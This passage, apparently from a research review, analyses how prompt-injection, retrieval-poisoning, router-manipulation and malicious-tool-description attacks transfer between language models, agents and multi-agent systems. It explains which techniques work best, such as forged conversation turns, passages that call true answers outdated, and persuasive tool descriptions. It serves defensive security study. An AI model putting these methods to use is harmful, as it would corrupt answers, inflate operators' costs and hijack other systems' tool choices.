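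Many attacks failed when repeated on the model they had originally succeeded against, so transfer rates understate how well attacks carry over between models. If attacks that succeeded on Opus work again on Opus 60% of the time, then a 44% success rate on other models means that switching models reduced their success by about a quarter. Each row of a transfer matrix should therefore be compared with its own repeat rate, and measuring that rate precisely would take more than one run per attack.

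### Templates and forged messages

Researchers searched the successful attacks from both competitions for near-copies, to see whether one template could work in many places. The largest cluster in the Arena had 63 attacks, all written by one participant, that presented the conversation as a simulation. They worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The paper takes their success on models from different developers as a sign of weaknesses in something the models share, such as instruction-following training.

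A cluster of successes is good evidence that such weaknesses exist, but it doesn't show how often the template failed. Across the competition, attempts that used a simulation, game or fictional framing succeeded 3.7% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. This template may have done better than its category as a whole, but "universal" here means that an attack worked at least once in many places.

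*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives a more useful figure, the share of scenarios in which one template succeeded. This was 58%, 50% and 45% on three Gemini models from the 1.5 and 2.0 generations, and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. The paper notes that most attacks were closely tailored to one model and one scenario, so templates like this were the exception.

Russinovich has clearer evidence on which kinds of instruction carry over. His attacks came from LLMail-Inject, an earlier competition to hijack an email assistant protected by various defences. He took the 2,018 distinct email texts that had fully succeeded there and replayed them on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that none of them targeted. With his own defence turned off, they succeeded in 128 of 2,052 trials (6.2%).

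Success rates varied widely by type of attack. Texts that forged conversation turns or imitated the format of tool calls succeeded 10–30% of the time, depending on the type and the model. They made up 90–97% of all successes on gpt-oss-20b and on a second model, Qwen3-30B. Texts that relied on encoding or other disguises succeeded about 0.4% of the time. The disguises had helped attacks evade detectors in the original competition, but they do not themselves make a new model follow instructions. Forged turns exploit the fact that all chat models learn to take instructions from text formatted as a user's or operator's message. When these attacks worked, the model's written reasoning often attributed the request to the user or the system.

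The Arena's results show the same pattern, but only slightly. Forged messages, fake message boundaries and ready-made tool calls had the highest transfer rates, at around 30%. Fake reasoning, which had the highest success rate in the competition, transferred 27% of the time. The paper suggests this may be because reasoning formats differ between models.

The two replay models also failed on many of the same emails. In the 1,537 trials that Russinovich ran on both, 105 attacks succeeded on gpt-oss-20b, 117 on Qwen3-30B and 62 on both. Chance alone would give about eight shared successes. Of the attacks that worked on gpt-oss-20b, 59% also worked on Qwen3-30B, and 53% transferred the other way. The two rates are close because a similar number of attacks succeeded on each model. If attack strength were a single scale and luck played no part, all 105 attacks that worked on gpt-oss-20b would also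 have worked on Qwen3-30B.

### The prompt as part of the target

The 6.2% success rate against gpt-oss-20b was low in large part because of the prompt. The system prompt for LLMail-Inject's email assistant warned against injected instructions, and a line in the user's message told the model not to follow instructions in the emails. When Russinovich removed both protections in a test of 256 trials, the success rate rose from 7.0% to 25.4%. With either one left in place, it stayed near 7%.

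The failed attacks help explain the size of the effect. In 73% of the failed attacks examined on gpt-oss-20b, the model quoted the attacker's request while refusing to carry it out. It had detected the injected instruction and had been told how to handle such instructions.

Transfer rates also varied with the defence around the model in the original competition. Russinovich looked at cases where a team sent the same email to two models under the same defence. Attacks that succeeded on the first model also succeeded on the second in 44 of 307 cases (14.3%). The rate was 4 of 88 under a defence that marks untrusted text, and 14 of 36 under one that uses a second language model as a judge. The teams chose what to resend, so these rates don't describe attacks in general, and some groups are too small to rank the defences with confidence.

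In the toy model, the threshold depends on both the LLM and its prompt. Removing two short pieces of text multiplied the success rate on gpt-oss-20b by 3.6, slightly more than the factor separating GPT-5, the most resistant model in the TRAP results, from DeepSeek-R1, the least resistant. The two experiments used different attacks, so the comparison is loose, but trimming a system prompt could change a system's exposure about as much as switching models.

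## Do agents and multi-step systems resist the same passages?

Most of the attacks described so far target a system that searches once and then answers. An agent can search again and compare what it finds, so a passage that fools the simpler system might not fool an agent. Korn found that the same passages succeeded about half as often on an agent. Zhang and colleagues tried their attacks on six more elaborate RAG frameworks and found that most worked nearly as well. These results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because Korn's attacker planted one passage among ten, while Zhang and colleagues' attacker supplied nearly all of five.

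### One planted passage, four designs

Korn ran 921 questions from Natural Questions through four designs, all using GPT-5-mini. He kept only questions for which a search of the clean collection returned a passage with the right answer in the top ten, so every design had correct evidence available. He tested each design on each question three times, once with nothing planted, once with a plainly written false passage, and once with a CorruptRAG-AK passage, which describes the correct answer as outdated.

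The plain pipeline gets ten passages. The agent's search tool also returns ten at a time, and another tool opens a particular document. In the debate, ten agents each read one of the ten passages and an aggregator combines their answers, so at most one agent reads the planted passage.

The recursive system's roughly 2,600 passages are the top 100 plus every other passage from the same Wikipedia articles. That is usually more than GPT-5-mini can read at once, so the system's code selects parts to send to the model.

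| Measure | Plain pipeline | Agent | Debate | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without an attack | 92.0% | 92.4% | 56.6% | 91.5% |
| ASR, CorruptRAG-AK | 81.9% | 43.8% | 45.5% | 24.4% |
| ASR, plain false passage (when retrieved) | 49.3% | 14.9% | 44.7% | 16.1% |
| Median time per question | 6.4 s | 11.0 s | 336.9 s | 79.5 s |

Both ASR rows cover only questions the design answered correctly without an attack. Three of the designs were equally accurate on clean documents, yet CorruptRAG-AK's success rates against them differ by up to 58 points.

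In one of Korn's examples, the question is who became CEO of Wipro in 2016. The plain pipeline gave the attacker's answer, Rishad Premji. The agent reported that several documents named Abid Ali Neemuchwala and one named Premji, and chose the majority answer. The recursive system correctly answered Neemuchwala without mentioning a conflict. The debate's aggregator listed both names as correct, although two agents had cited documents for Neemuchwala and only one had named Premji.

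### A hedge counts as a success

The debate's answer to the Wipro question matters for reading the table. Korn counts an attack as successful if the response contains the target answer and a language-model judge doesn't class the response as correct. A response that offers both answers can therefore count as a success. Korn also reports how often each design committed to a wrong answer and how often it hedged. These figures cover all 921 questions under CorruptRAG-AK:

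| Design | ASR | Committed to a wrong answer | Hedged between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pipeline | 83.0% | 72.6% | 10.9% |
| Agent | 45.9% | 29.3% | 18.2% |
| Debate | 51.9% | 1.5% | 52.2% |
| Recursive | 27.0% | 29.2% | 1.5% |

The debate system committed to a wrong answer only 14 times, so nearly all of the attack's successes against it must be hedges. The agent and the recursive system committed to wrong answers equally often, and most of the 19-point gap between their ASRs comes from the agent's hedging. The recursive system was also wrong on 6.8% of clean questions, so the attack did not cause all of its errors. Whether a hedge should count as a success depends on the attacker's goal. It would satisfy an attacker who wants to cast doubt on a true answer, but might not satisfy one who needs the user to believe a false one.

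The debate system's failure to give definite answers isn't much of a defence, because it also gave none for 41.4% of questions when nothing was planted. Korn's results are weak evidence about debate in general, because he reimplemented a published design, MADAM-RAG, with GPT-5-mini in place of its local models, and the original work reported much better performance. They do show that an aggregator can undo the advantage of nine clean passages if it treats every agent's claim as equally credible.

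### Dilution or better reasoning?

The recursive system may resist the attack because it compares evidence more carefully, or because it dilutes the planted passage, which is one of 2,600 instead of one of ten. Korn says his design can't separate these explanations. He argues that dilution is not the full explanation, because the system remained robust even though the plain false passage entered its material for 94.5% of questions, compared with 61.5% for the other designs. But dilution would produce this result too, because taking in more text makes the planted passage both more likely to be included and a smaller share of the total.

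The two designs' conditional success rates also don't measure quite the same thing. In the plain pipeline, "retrieved" means that the passage was in the prompt, whereas the recursive system's code may filter a passage out of its material before the model reads it.

The agent resisted the plain false passage about as well as the recursive system did, though it received only ten passages per search. This is some evidence that resistance doesn't require thousands of clean passages. Korn couldn't simply give the plain pipeline the same text as the recursive system, because about 90% of the recursive system's inputs were too long for GPT-5-mini's context window. Running the recursive system on the plain pipeline's ten passages would be an easier test.

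It is also unclear how much of the agent's resistance came from searching again. An agent needs at least two model calls, one to request a search and one to answer, yet its median time was less than double the plain pipeline's, so it may often have searched only once or twice. In that case, some of its resistance could come from how it treats passages returned by a tool. Testing an agent limited to one search would help measure that effect.

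### Retrieval and framing

CorruptRAG-AK beat the plain false passage on every design. It has two advantages: it opens with the target question, so the retriever returns it almost every time, and its claim that the correct answer is outdated may be more persuasive. Korn measured the second advantage, framing, on questions where both passages were retrieved:

framing effect = ASR(CorruptRAG-AK) − ASR(plain false passage).

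He attributed the rest of the overall gap to retrieval. The table gives percentage points.

| Design | Total advantage | Retrieval | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pipeline | 50.2 | 18.0 | 32.2 |
| Agent | 34.5 | 4.3 | 30.2 |
| Debate | 17.7 | 19.5 | −1.8 |
| Recursive | 8.4 | 0.2 | 8.2 |

Korn concludes that framing accounts for most of the advantage on three of the four designs, and that defences should therefore focus on how the model handles what it reads. For the plain pipeline, that conclusion depends on which effect is counted first. If framing is counted first, it helps only on the 61.5% of questions where the plain passage was already retrieved, so it adds about 20 points (0.615 × 32.2), and better retrieval adds the other 30. The same calculation for the agent gives about 19 points for framing and 16 for retrieval.

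Both orders are valid. The two factors multiply, so part of the advantage belongs to both. Korn's figure of 4.3 points for the agent is small because a plain false passage rarely fooled the agent even when retrieved, so retrieving it more often gained much less than retrieving a persuasive passage more often.

Framing made no detectable difference to the debate system (95% interval −7.2 to +3.8 points). Korn suggests that the debate may filter out persuasive language before the final answer. A simpler explanation is that the aggregator lists any answer an agent reports, so it matters little how convincing the passage was.

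Korn also found that 63% of the agent's wrong answers repeated phrases typical of the attack, such as "outdated" or "latest data", compared with 34% of the plain pipeline's. He takes this as a sign that searching can amplify the attacker's framing. But the agent tends to describe its search in its answers, so it has more chances to repeat what it read. It also resisted most of the plain passages, so its remaining errors may come disproportionately from questions where the framing persuaded it.

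The designs tended to fail on the same questions. All four failed on 119 questions and none failed on 114. If their failures were independent, the overall rates would predict about 49 and 30. The plain pipeline failed on 94.7% of the questions where at least one design failed. The correct answers had a median length of 15 characters on the questions where all four failed, compared with 56 where none did. Korn suggests that a name or date is easier to replace with a believable fake than an explanation is.

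### Six other frameworks

Zhang and colleagues tested six frameworks with the same passages they had used on the plain pipeline. The table gives the ASR on Natural Questions. The last column gives results with the medium expansion, which adds five correct passages per question.

| Framework | What it does differently | Black-box PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG-AK | Planted instruction to refuse | CorruptRAG-AK, expanded corpus |
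|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pipeline | – | 62% | 88% | 85% | 50% |
| AAR | Uses another retriever | 66% | 89% | 87% | 65% |
| SuRe | Drafts several answers and compares summaries of their evidence | 48% | 63% | 47% | 19% |
| Adaptive-RAG | Uses a classifier to decide whether to search | 55% | 83% | 85% | 42% |
| IRCoT | Searches until its response contains an answer | 60% | 87% | 85% | 39% |
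| RQRAG | Splits the question into smaller ones | 70% | 73% | 2% | 25% |
| FLARE | Searches only if the model is unsure of its first draft | 11% | 12% | 2% | 4% |

AAR mainly changes the retriever, so it is barely a different architecture. IRCoT searches in a loop, but it stops once it has an answer, unlike an agent that then looks for a second source. A planted passage supplies an answer straight away, so the loop gives little protection.

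SuRe and RQRAG helped more when there was correct evidence to find. SuRe reduced CorruptRAG-AK's success rate by about a quarter on the original corpus, from 88% to 63%, and by more than half on the expanded one, from 50% to 19%. RQRAG reduced it by about a sixth on the original corpus and a half on the expanded one. But this pattern doesn't hold for every attack. On the expanded corpus, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 24% of the time against RQRAG and 11% against the plain pipeline.

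FLARE, which uses adaptive retrieval, resisted poisoned passages by far the best, and Zhang and colleagues recommend the approach as a promising defence. The model first drafts an answer from memory, and the system searches only if the model assigns that draft a low probability. Otherwise the system retrieves nothing, so a poisoned passage can't affect the answer.

But the system also loses the benefit of good documents. On the large expansion, one of the CorruptRAG variants failed completely on both the plain pipeline and FLARE, so their accuracy can be compared fairly there. The plain pipeline answered 97% of questions correctly and FLARE 76%. These questions also suit a model that drafts from memory, whereas a company's chatbot asked about the refund policy would have to search for it or guess confidently.

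Skipping some searches doesn't by itself protect a system. Adaptive-RAG can also answer without retrieval, but CorruptRAG-AK succeeded against it 83% of the time, presumably because Adaptive-RAG's classifier sent most of these questions to the retriever.

### Conversations and memory

In another test, Zhang and colleagues turned each target question into a five-turn conversation. The user's last message rephrases the target question, often using pronouns for things mentioned earlier. The system rewrites that message as a standalone question before searching.

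With GPT-4o-mini, black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 44%, and its share of the retrieved passages fell from 96% to 65%. These nearly proportional falls support the researchers' explanation that rewriting the question hinders retrieval. That explanation doesn't account for why the success rate of planted instructions to give the target answer fell from 94% to 17% when their share of the passages fell only from 91% to 52%. These instructions contain the original question, so a model answering a reworded one may not follow them.

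The conversations may also have helped the model. Another language model that could see the correct answer wrote them, including the assistant's earlier replies, so some might contain hints.

The refusal attacks are harder to interpret in this setting. BadRAG and Phantom each had a measured ASR of 20% on GPT-4o-mini, and 69% and 73% respectively on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but essentially none of their text appeared in the results, so the planted passages can't have caused those refusals. A planted instruction to refuse had an ASR of 80% on Claude, but without the refusal rate for the same conversations with no attack, we can't tell how many of those refusals the attack caused.

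The last of these tests used a ReAct agent with a memory of 10,000 examples. The agent retrieves examples similar to the question and uses them to plan its answer. CorruptRAG-AK succeeded 51% of the time on GPT-4o, 66% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 94% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the extra complexity of agents doesn't hinder these attacks.

This test made the malicious entries unusually easy to retrieve. The system compares each memory entry's stored embedding with the question, and the researchers gave each malicious entry the embedding of the target question, so no real entry could match better. The results are therefore close to conditional ASRs. The questions also have yes-or-no answers, so any ordinary mistake can count as a success for an attacker who wants the wrong answer.

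### Why the studies disagree

The number of planted passages probably explains most of the disagreement. An agent that counts sources can side with the majority when one passage in ten is false, but counting makes it more likely to accept the false answer when the attacker wrote nearly every passage it retrieved. This difference doesn't show up in the plain pipeline, where CorruptRAG-AK succeeded at similar rates when the attacker wrote one of ten passages (83% for Korn) and nearly all of five (88% for Zhang and colleagues).

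The systems also differ in what they do after the first search. Korn's agent could look for corroboration and had correct passages to find. IRCoT stopped at the first answer, and the memory agent received entries that matched its question perfectly. Zou and colleagues' ReAct test falls between the two studies because they planted five passages per question and the agent resisted only some of the attacks.

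The attacker's goal can matter even more than the number of passages. In *KidnapRAG*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested PoisonedRAG with an attacker who wanted the agent to give the same harmful, off-topic response to every question. They planted five documents for every search query they had seen the agent make, each starting with that query. PoisonedRAG still succeeded only 0–10% of the time on two kinds of agent, including ReAct. On HotpotQA, it succeeded at most 8% of the time on their ReAct agents, compared with 58% in Zou and colleagues' test, where the target was a believable wrong answer. The models also differed, but it is much easier to make an agent name the wrong director for a film than to make it reply with something unrelated.

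The low ASR also understates the damage. With Qwen2.5-32B running the ReAct agent on HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG reduced the share of responses containing the correct answer from 68% to 44%, while its ASR was 8%. Those lost answers matter to an operator even when the attacker doesn't get the intended response.

### Attacks built for agents

Korn's attacks were not adapted to any of his designs, so an attacker who knows the target is an agent might do better. Choi and colleagues' own attack spreads its material over several documents that lead the agent from one search to the next, until it is searching for things that only the attacker has written about. The attack exploits the agent's freedom to search again, which helps the agent recover from a single false passage. It succeeded 23–78% of the time, depending on the agent, model and dataset. Combining all the material in one document cut the rate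 on HotpotQA from 39% to 12% with one model and from 51% to 6% with another.

Agents that search the live web face a similar trade-off. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes work in which cross-checking often diluted the influence of a single planted page, but coordinated entries in the results of every search were considerably more effective. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which studies tampered retrievers, notes that success on one search doesn't guarantee success over the agent's whole series of searches.

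A single page can still be enough to mislead an agent. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) added one unreliable website to the results of an agent's first search and left any later searches alone. The highest ASR among 17 models was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in a simple workflow that searches once with the user's exact words. Reasoning models and systems that made better use of their searches were generally more resistant. These rates apply only when the page appears in the results, because the researchers placed it there, and only to test cases that had already worked on a baseline agent.

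Dilution may also protect less than the small share of planted text would suggest. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested systems that run many searches and write long reports. Poisoning an entire Reddit community produced citation rates of 30–53%, even though the planted text made up 0.5–4% of what the agents retrieved. The attacker didn't need to know the user's wording or the agent's searches, because reports on many common topics kept drawing on the same user-written pages. Getting an agent to cite planted text is easier than getting it to reach a false conclusion, but a citation may be enough for an attacker promoting a product.

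## Can routers, tool selectors and multi-agent systems be attacked by transfer?

Before a model answers a question, other parts of the system may have chosen which model gets it and which tools that model can use. Shafran and colleagues call the software that makes these choices the LLM control plane, and say it has integrity if adversarial queries can't subvert its decisions. Attacks built on one router or tool selector often work on another, but a high success rate can be misleading, because a router that sends 98% of queries to the expensive model may have done so before the attack.

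### Raising a router's score

Shafran and colleagues attacked four open-source threshold routers, which differ in how they score a query. The similarity router compares the query's embedding with those of training queries. The matrix router also works from an embedding, using matrix factorisation. The BERT router is a small text classifier, and the LLM router is a version of Llama-3-8B that rates how hard a query is.

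The attacker puts a short, mostly meaningless string in front of a query to raise the score the router gives it, and the same string can work on many queries. Asking the router to treat the query as complex did not work well, presumably because these routers score text instead of following instructions in it. The model that answers the query usually ignores the string.

The main measure is the upgrade rate, the share of queries originally sent to the weak model that go to the strong model once the string is added. When the attacker could use the target router's own scores, upgrade rates ranged from 73% to 100% across the four routers and three question sets. The sets were 72 open-ended questions from MT-Bench, 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 100 maths problems from GSM8K.

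An operator's bill depends on the total share of queries that reach the strong model. If that share is p before the attack, u is the upgrade rate and d is the share of strong-model queries that the attack accidentally sends to the weak model, then

share after the attack = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)u.

For the LLM router on MT-Bench, p was 57%, u was 73% and d was zero, which gives the 88% that the researchers measured. The similarity router's upgrade rate on the same questions was 100%, but it was already sending 81% of them to the strong model, so only about 14 questions were left to upgrade.

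### Why calibration matters

Operators choose the threshold by running the router on sample queries, and a threshold that suits one kind of query may not suit another. Shafran and colleagues wanted about half of the queries to reach the strong model. When they set the threshold using ordinary chatbot conversations and applied it to MMLU and GSM8K, about 98% of those queries went to the strong model even without an attack. They then recalibrated the routers for each question set.

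If they had kept the first threshold, an attack that did nothing would have scored 98% by total share, and a perfect attack would have scored 100%. The upgrade rate avoids this problem, but it would have been calculated from about two questions in every hundred.

The upgrade rate can also mislead when an attack pushes queries both ways. *RerouteGuard* tests the reverse attack, which tries to send hard queries to the weak model. In one test on the LLM router with GSM8K, the reported success rate was 8.6%, meaning that the attack moved 8.6% of the strong model's queries to the weak one. But the weak model's share of all queries fell from 50% to 47.8%, so the attack must also have moved about 13% of the weak model's queries to the strong one, the opposite of its aim.

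The harm from a successful attack closely follows the weak model's total share of requests. The same paper tests harmful requests on a system where the weak model gave harmful responses 76% of the time and the strong one 10.4%. An attack on the matrix router raised the weak model's share from 50% to 96.2%, and harmful responses rose from 42.8% to 73.4%. Weighting each model's rate by its new share predicts 73.5%.

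### From one open router to another

To test transfer, Shafran and colleagues built strings on one router and used them on the other three. The table shows upgrade rates when they built a separate string for each query. Each cell gives the results for MT-Bench, MMLU and GSM8K, in that order.

| String built on | Similarity router | Matrix router | BERT router | LLM router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity router | – | 100 / 96 / 100% | 83 / 57 / 68% | 71 / 89 / 74% |
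| Matrix router | 100 / 95 / 100% | – | 83 / 43 / 73% | 48 / 83 / 68% |
| BERT router | 100 / 74 / 81% | 73 / 13 / 65% | – | 52 / 83 / 70% |
| LLM router | 100 / 77 / 88% | 67 / 11 / 54% | 83 / 30 / 64% | – |

The average is 73%, compared with nearly 100% for strings built on the target itself. Strings that work on many queries also transferred. Those built on the matrix router had upgrade rates of 100%, 82% and 92% on the similarity router.

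The similarity router was the easiest target, but differences in robustness can't explain all the results in the table. On MMLU, strings from the similarity router and the BERT router did about equally well against the LLM router (89% and 83%), but very differently against the matrix router (96% and 13%). If the strings differed only in strength, the gap should not be so much larger on one target than on the other. The similarity and matrix routers both use embeddings of the query, which may explain why strings transfer easily between them. Retrievers showed a similar pattern, with optimised strings transferring best between related models.

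These four routers are also more alike than an attacker could usually expect, because their developers trained them all on the same set of queries and human preferences. An attacker targeting a company's private router could not be sure that its training data were similar.

*RerouteGuard* repeats the transfer test on the same four routers, with the threshold set so that exactly half of each question set goes to the strong model. For most of its six groups of attack strings, the success rate was above 60% in more than half of the 12 combinations of router and question set. The paper calls this moderate and inconsistent transfer. That description may overstate the transfer, because the 12 combinations include the router on which the attacker built the strings.

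On GSM8K, strings built on the similarity and matrix routers transferred well except to the LLM router. The BERT router was the easiest target, and every transferred attack on it succeeded more than 86% of the time. In the earlier table, the success rates against the BERT router on GSM8K were only 64–73%. The two papers used different strings and calibrated differently, so a router's rank in one test is a poor guide to how it would do in another.

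The same paper tests a "box-free" attacker, who supposedly knows nothing about the router. This attacker collects queries that routers score as complex and asks GPT-4o to write a prefix with the same features. However, the researchers chose those queries using scores from the four routers they then attacked. Even with that information, the prefix succeeded only 41% of the time on the LLM router with GSM8K, and an attacker with no access might do worse.

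### Why pushing queries up is easier

Raising a query's score seems to be easier than lowering it. In *RerouteGuard*, strings meant to make the LLM router choose the weak model had the opposite effect on MMLU, reducing the weak model's share from 50% to 32.5%. The paper suggests that any added string makes a query look more complex, particularly if it contains rare words.

This would help explain why upward attacks transfer. Routers differ in how they score queries, but all are built to detect difficulty, and most may score a strange jumble of words as difficult. The paper also found that, inside the LLM router, easy queries with attack strings looked more like hard queries than like other easy ones. Strangeness can't be the full explanation, though, because Shafran and colleagues found that strings made without optimisation did much worse.

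### Commercial routers

Shafran and colleagues tried 40 strings, ten from each open router, on three commercial services in late 2024. They used the MT-Bench questions and had no access to the services' scores.

The strings transferred strongly to Unify, a router whose design the attacker didn't know. Unify originally sent 49% of the questions to GPT-4o and the rest to the cheaper Mixtral 8x7B. The strings had average upgrade rates of 79–91%, depending on the router they came from, and raised the total cost by a factor of about 1.7.

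NotDiamond was much more resistant. It already sent 82% of the queries to GPT-4o, and the strings upgraded 15–21% of the others while downgrading 1–3% of queries. If the 1–3% is a share of the queries first sent to GPT-4o, the model's total share rose by no more than about three percentage points. With a different strong model and a more even starting split, the upgrade rate was still only 13–16%.

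OpenRouter sent 96% of the original questions to Llama-3-70B. Nine of the 40 strings moved all of these to GPT-4o, and the other 31, including all ten from the BERT router, had no effect. The average upgrade rate was therefore about 23%, although each string's own rate was either 0% or 100%. An attacker who can see which model answered can try a few strings and keep one that works, after which the cost of answering is more than eight times higher.

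### Learning from the target's choices

An attacker can build a surrogate that resembles the target. In *Route to Rome Attack*, Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026) sent 120 queries to each target router and recorded which model it chose. They then trained a surrogate that combines several open routers with a small trainable one, and used it to build a string to append to each query. When a target was one of the open routers, they left it out of the surrogate.

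They define the attack success rate as the total share of queries sent to strong models, so it has to be compared with the share without an attack. The table gives averages over six question sets. It includes their rerun of the 2025 attack by Shafran and colleagues, as well as a simple baseline that asks the model to think step by step.

| Target router | No attack | 2025 attack | "Step by step" | New attack |
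|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT router | 40% | 77% | 52% | 89% |
| Matrix router | 56% | 88% | 54% | 95% |
| RouterDC | 72% | 87% | 79% | 94% |
| GraphRouter | 64% | 63% | 65% | 87% |
| P2L | 67% | 59% | 74% | 74% |
| OpenRouter | 27% | 44% | 42% | 74% |

The 2025 attack works well on the two routers from its original experiments and fairly well on RouterDC. It has no effect on GraphRouter and makes P2L choose strong models less often. The 59% on P2L would look like a moderately successful attack without the first column for comparison. GraphRouter sends every GSM8K question to a strong model even without an attack, so all the attacks score 100% in that case.

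The new attack does better almost everywhere, though on P2L it only matches the request to think step by step. It seems to work better when the surrogate imitates the target more closely. Raising the number of queries from 80 to 120 increased the success rate on the BERT router from 58% to 87%. Collecting the 120 answers cost $0.98.

The OpenRouter results need more caution. Without an attack, the share of GSM8K questions going to strong models averaged 37% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 53 points, so the service's routing must have changed drastically between runs. Some of the rise to 74% could be due to that instability, although the 2025 attack and the step-by-step request reached only 44% and 42%.

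Tang and colleagues also tried the string from OpenRouter on GPT-5's automatic mode, which doesn't reveal its routing. With the string added, the answers to 50 questions looked more like those of the slower "Thinking" mode, and a language-model judge preferred them 64% of the time. This is weak evidence that the attack transferred, because the 95% interval for 50 comparisons runs from about 50% to 76%, and the string might have changed the style of an answer without changing which model wrote it.

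### Choosing the attacker's tool

An attacker usually has to control the query to attack a router, but can attack tool selection just by publishing a tool with a misleading description. In ToolHijacker, a no-box attack by Shi and colleagues, the attacker knows the kind of task to hijack, such as checking the weather, but not how users will phrase it.

The attacker prepares the malicious tool description on a shadow pipeline, using five phrasings of the task and some other tool descriptions, all invented, and revises it until the shadow model chooses the tool. As in PoisonedRAG, one part of the text is aimed at the retriever and the rest at the model. Depending on the version of the attack, either a language model rewrites the part aimed at the model or an algorithm optimises it token by token.

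The researchers used two tool libraries, MetaTool with 199 ordinary tools and ToolBench with 9,650. They tested seven tasks in each library and phrased each task 100 ways. The target's retriever was a closed OpenAI model. The table shows how often five of the eight target models, all from 2024, chose the malicious tool.

| Target model | MetaTool, rewritten | MetaTool, optimised | ToolBench, rewritten | ToolBench, optimised |
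|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 93% | 100% | 78% | 96% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.7% | 99% | 89% | 96% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83% | 79% | 80% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 93% | 92% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 92% | 85% | 84% |

The shadow model was Llama-3.3-70B for the rewritten version and Llama-3-8B for the optimised one. Both versions transferred well to models from other developers. In ToolBench, the retriever returned the rewritten description for 95% of queries, and GPT-4o chose the tool in about 89% of those cases. But each library had only seven malicious descriptions, so the 700 test queries amount to far fewer than 700 independent tests.

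Further tests on a single MetaTool task compared different shadow models. The choice hardly mattered for the rewritten version, whose average success across the eight targets stayed between 95% and 99.5%. The optimised version depended more on the shadow model. Descriptions built on Llama-2-7B succeeded every time on Llama-3-8B but only 34% of the time on Llama-3-70B. As with retrievers, readable text transferred more reliably than text optimised against one model.

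An attack can also fail because the shadow system was too easy to attack. Each MetaTool task has four or five suitable tools. When the attacker prepared against only one rival tool, success fell as the real system's shortlist grew from one tool to five, by 16% for the rewritten version and 50% for the optimised one. Preparing against four rival tools removed the problem. The optimised version also succeeded only 32% of the time when prepared on a single phrasing of the task, compared with 98% when prepared on seven.

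These descriptions work more like false passages than injected commands, because they make claims about what the tool does and contain no obvious command for a model to ignore. Shi and colleagues also tested two models fine-tuned to ignore instructions in outside text, and both still chose the malicious tool at least 87% of the time. A plain command naming the tool succeeded against GPT-4o only 4% of the time in MetaTool and 27% in ToolBench, mostly because the retriever rarely returned it.

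### Persuasion and the 20% baseline

A legitimate company might also want agents to choose its tool over equally good competitors. Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *ToolTweak*, using ten tasks with five suitable tools for each. An agent with no preference would choose each tool 20% of the time, so the attack is judged against that baseline. Before the attack, agents can choose individual tools much more or less often than that.

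In their attack, a language model rewrites a tool's name and description over ten rounds, using feedback on how often the agent chose the tool. They compared it with four fixed sentences of praise, which claim, for example, that the tool is widely trusted and the most effective for its purpose. The table gives the average selection rate over all the tools.

| Agent's model | No attack | Rewritten over ten rounds | Fixed praise |
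|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20% | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19% | 74% | 76% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20% | 51% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19% | 49% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20% | 46% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 34% | 38% |

In the middle column, the same model was both attacker and victim, so those figures are not transfer rates, although the paper also reports strong transfer between open and closed models. The fixed praise is better evidence about transfer because nobody tuned it to any of these models. It raised the selection rate on all six and beat the tuned attack on five. Much of the vulnerability must therefore be shared by the models, and an attacker may not need a surrogate to exploit it.

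The comparison probably makes the tuned attack look better than it is, because its score for each tool is the best of its ten rounds. If the rewrites had no effect and the agent picked the tool at random 20% of the time, the best of ten rounds with 100 queries each would typically be about 26%. Real agents are less random, but Sneh and colleagues count any rise above the original rate as a success, so some small successes may be noise.

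A 34% selection rate on Llama 3.1 is a modest effect, whereas 34% would be alarming for an attack that runs malicious code. To compare tools with different starting points, the researchers divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised improvement = (best rate − original rate) / (100% − original rate).

This gives about 77% for DeepSeek and 18% for Llama, using the averages above. The same calculation would make router results easier to compare. Using the averages in the router table, the new attack achieved 82% of the possible gain on the BERT router but only 21% on P2L, although its raw scores of 89% and 74% are much closer.

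### From one choice to many

A multi-agent system makes many choices of this kind. A coordinating model may pick an agent for each part of a task, read its reply and then decide what to do next. Shafran and colleagues describe such a run as a transcript

T = (i₁, z₁), (i₂, z₂), …, (iₘ, zₘ),

where iⱼ is the model called at step j and zⱼ is the text it receives. The operator's policy is a rule about which transcripts are acceptable, for example that the expensive model handles at most half of the calls. Their own experiments cover only the simplest case, a router that makes one choice (m = 1).

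In a multi-agent system, the overall success rate depends on how many steps the attacker needs to divert. Suppose a transferred attack has a 20% chance of working at each of five steps, independently. It succeeds 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵) if one diverted step is enough, but only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵) if all five must be diverted. We therefore can't apply a router or tool selector's success rate to a multi-agent system without knowing how the system's steps depend on one another. In practice they won't be independent, because one agent's output becomes another's input.

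Adding more decision-makers doesn't necessarily help either, because voting protects a system only when most of the voters resist the attack on their own. *RerouteGuard* tests a defence in which the four open routers vote on where to send each query. Strings tuned using a router's scores succeeded 86–100% of the time against the individual routers and 99% of the time against the vote. The paper takes this as a sign that the strings transfer between routers. They do, but the vote adds little evidence of a shared weakness, because at least three of the four routers would fail together about 98% of the time even if they failed independently at their individual rates.

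In Korn's debate system, by contrast, nearly all of the agents were safe, but the aggregator passed on the false answer. A majority vote would probably have discarded it. How easily an attack spreads through a multi-agent system therefore depends on how many agents read the attacker's text and on what the coordinator does when they disagree. Testing the agents one at a time can't show either of these.

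## What counts as a successful attack?

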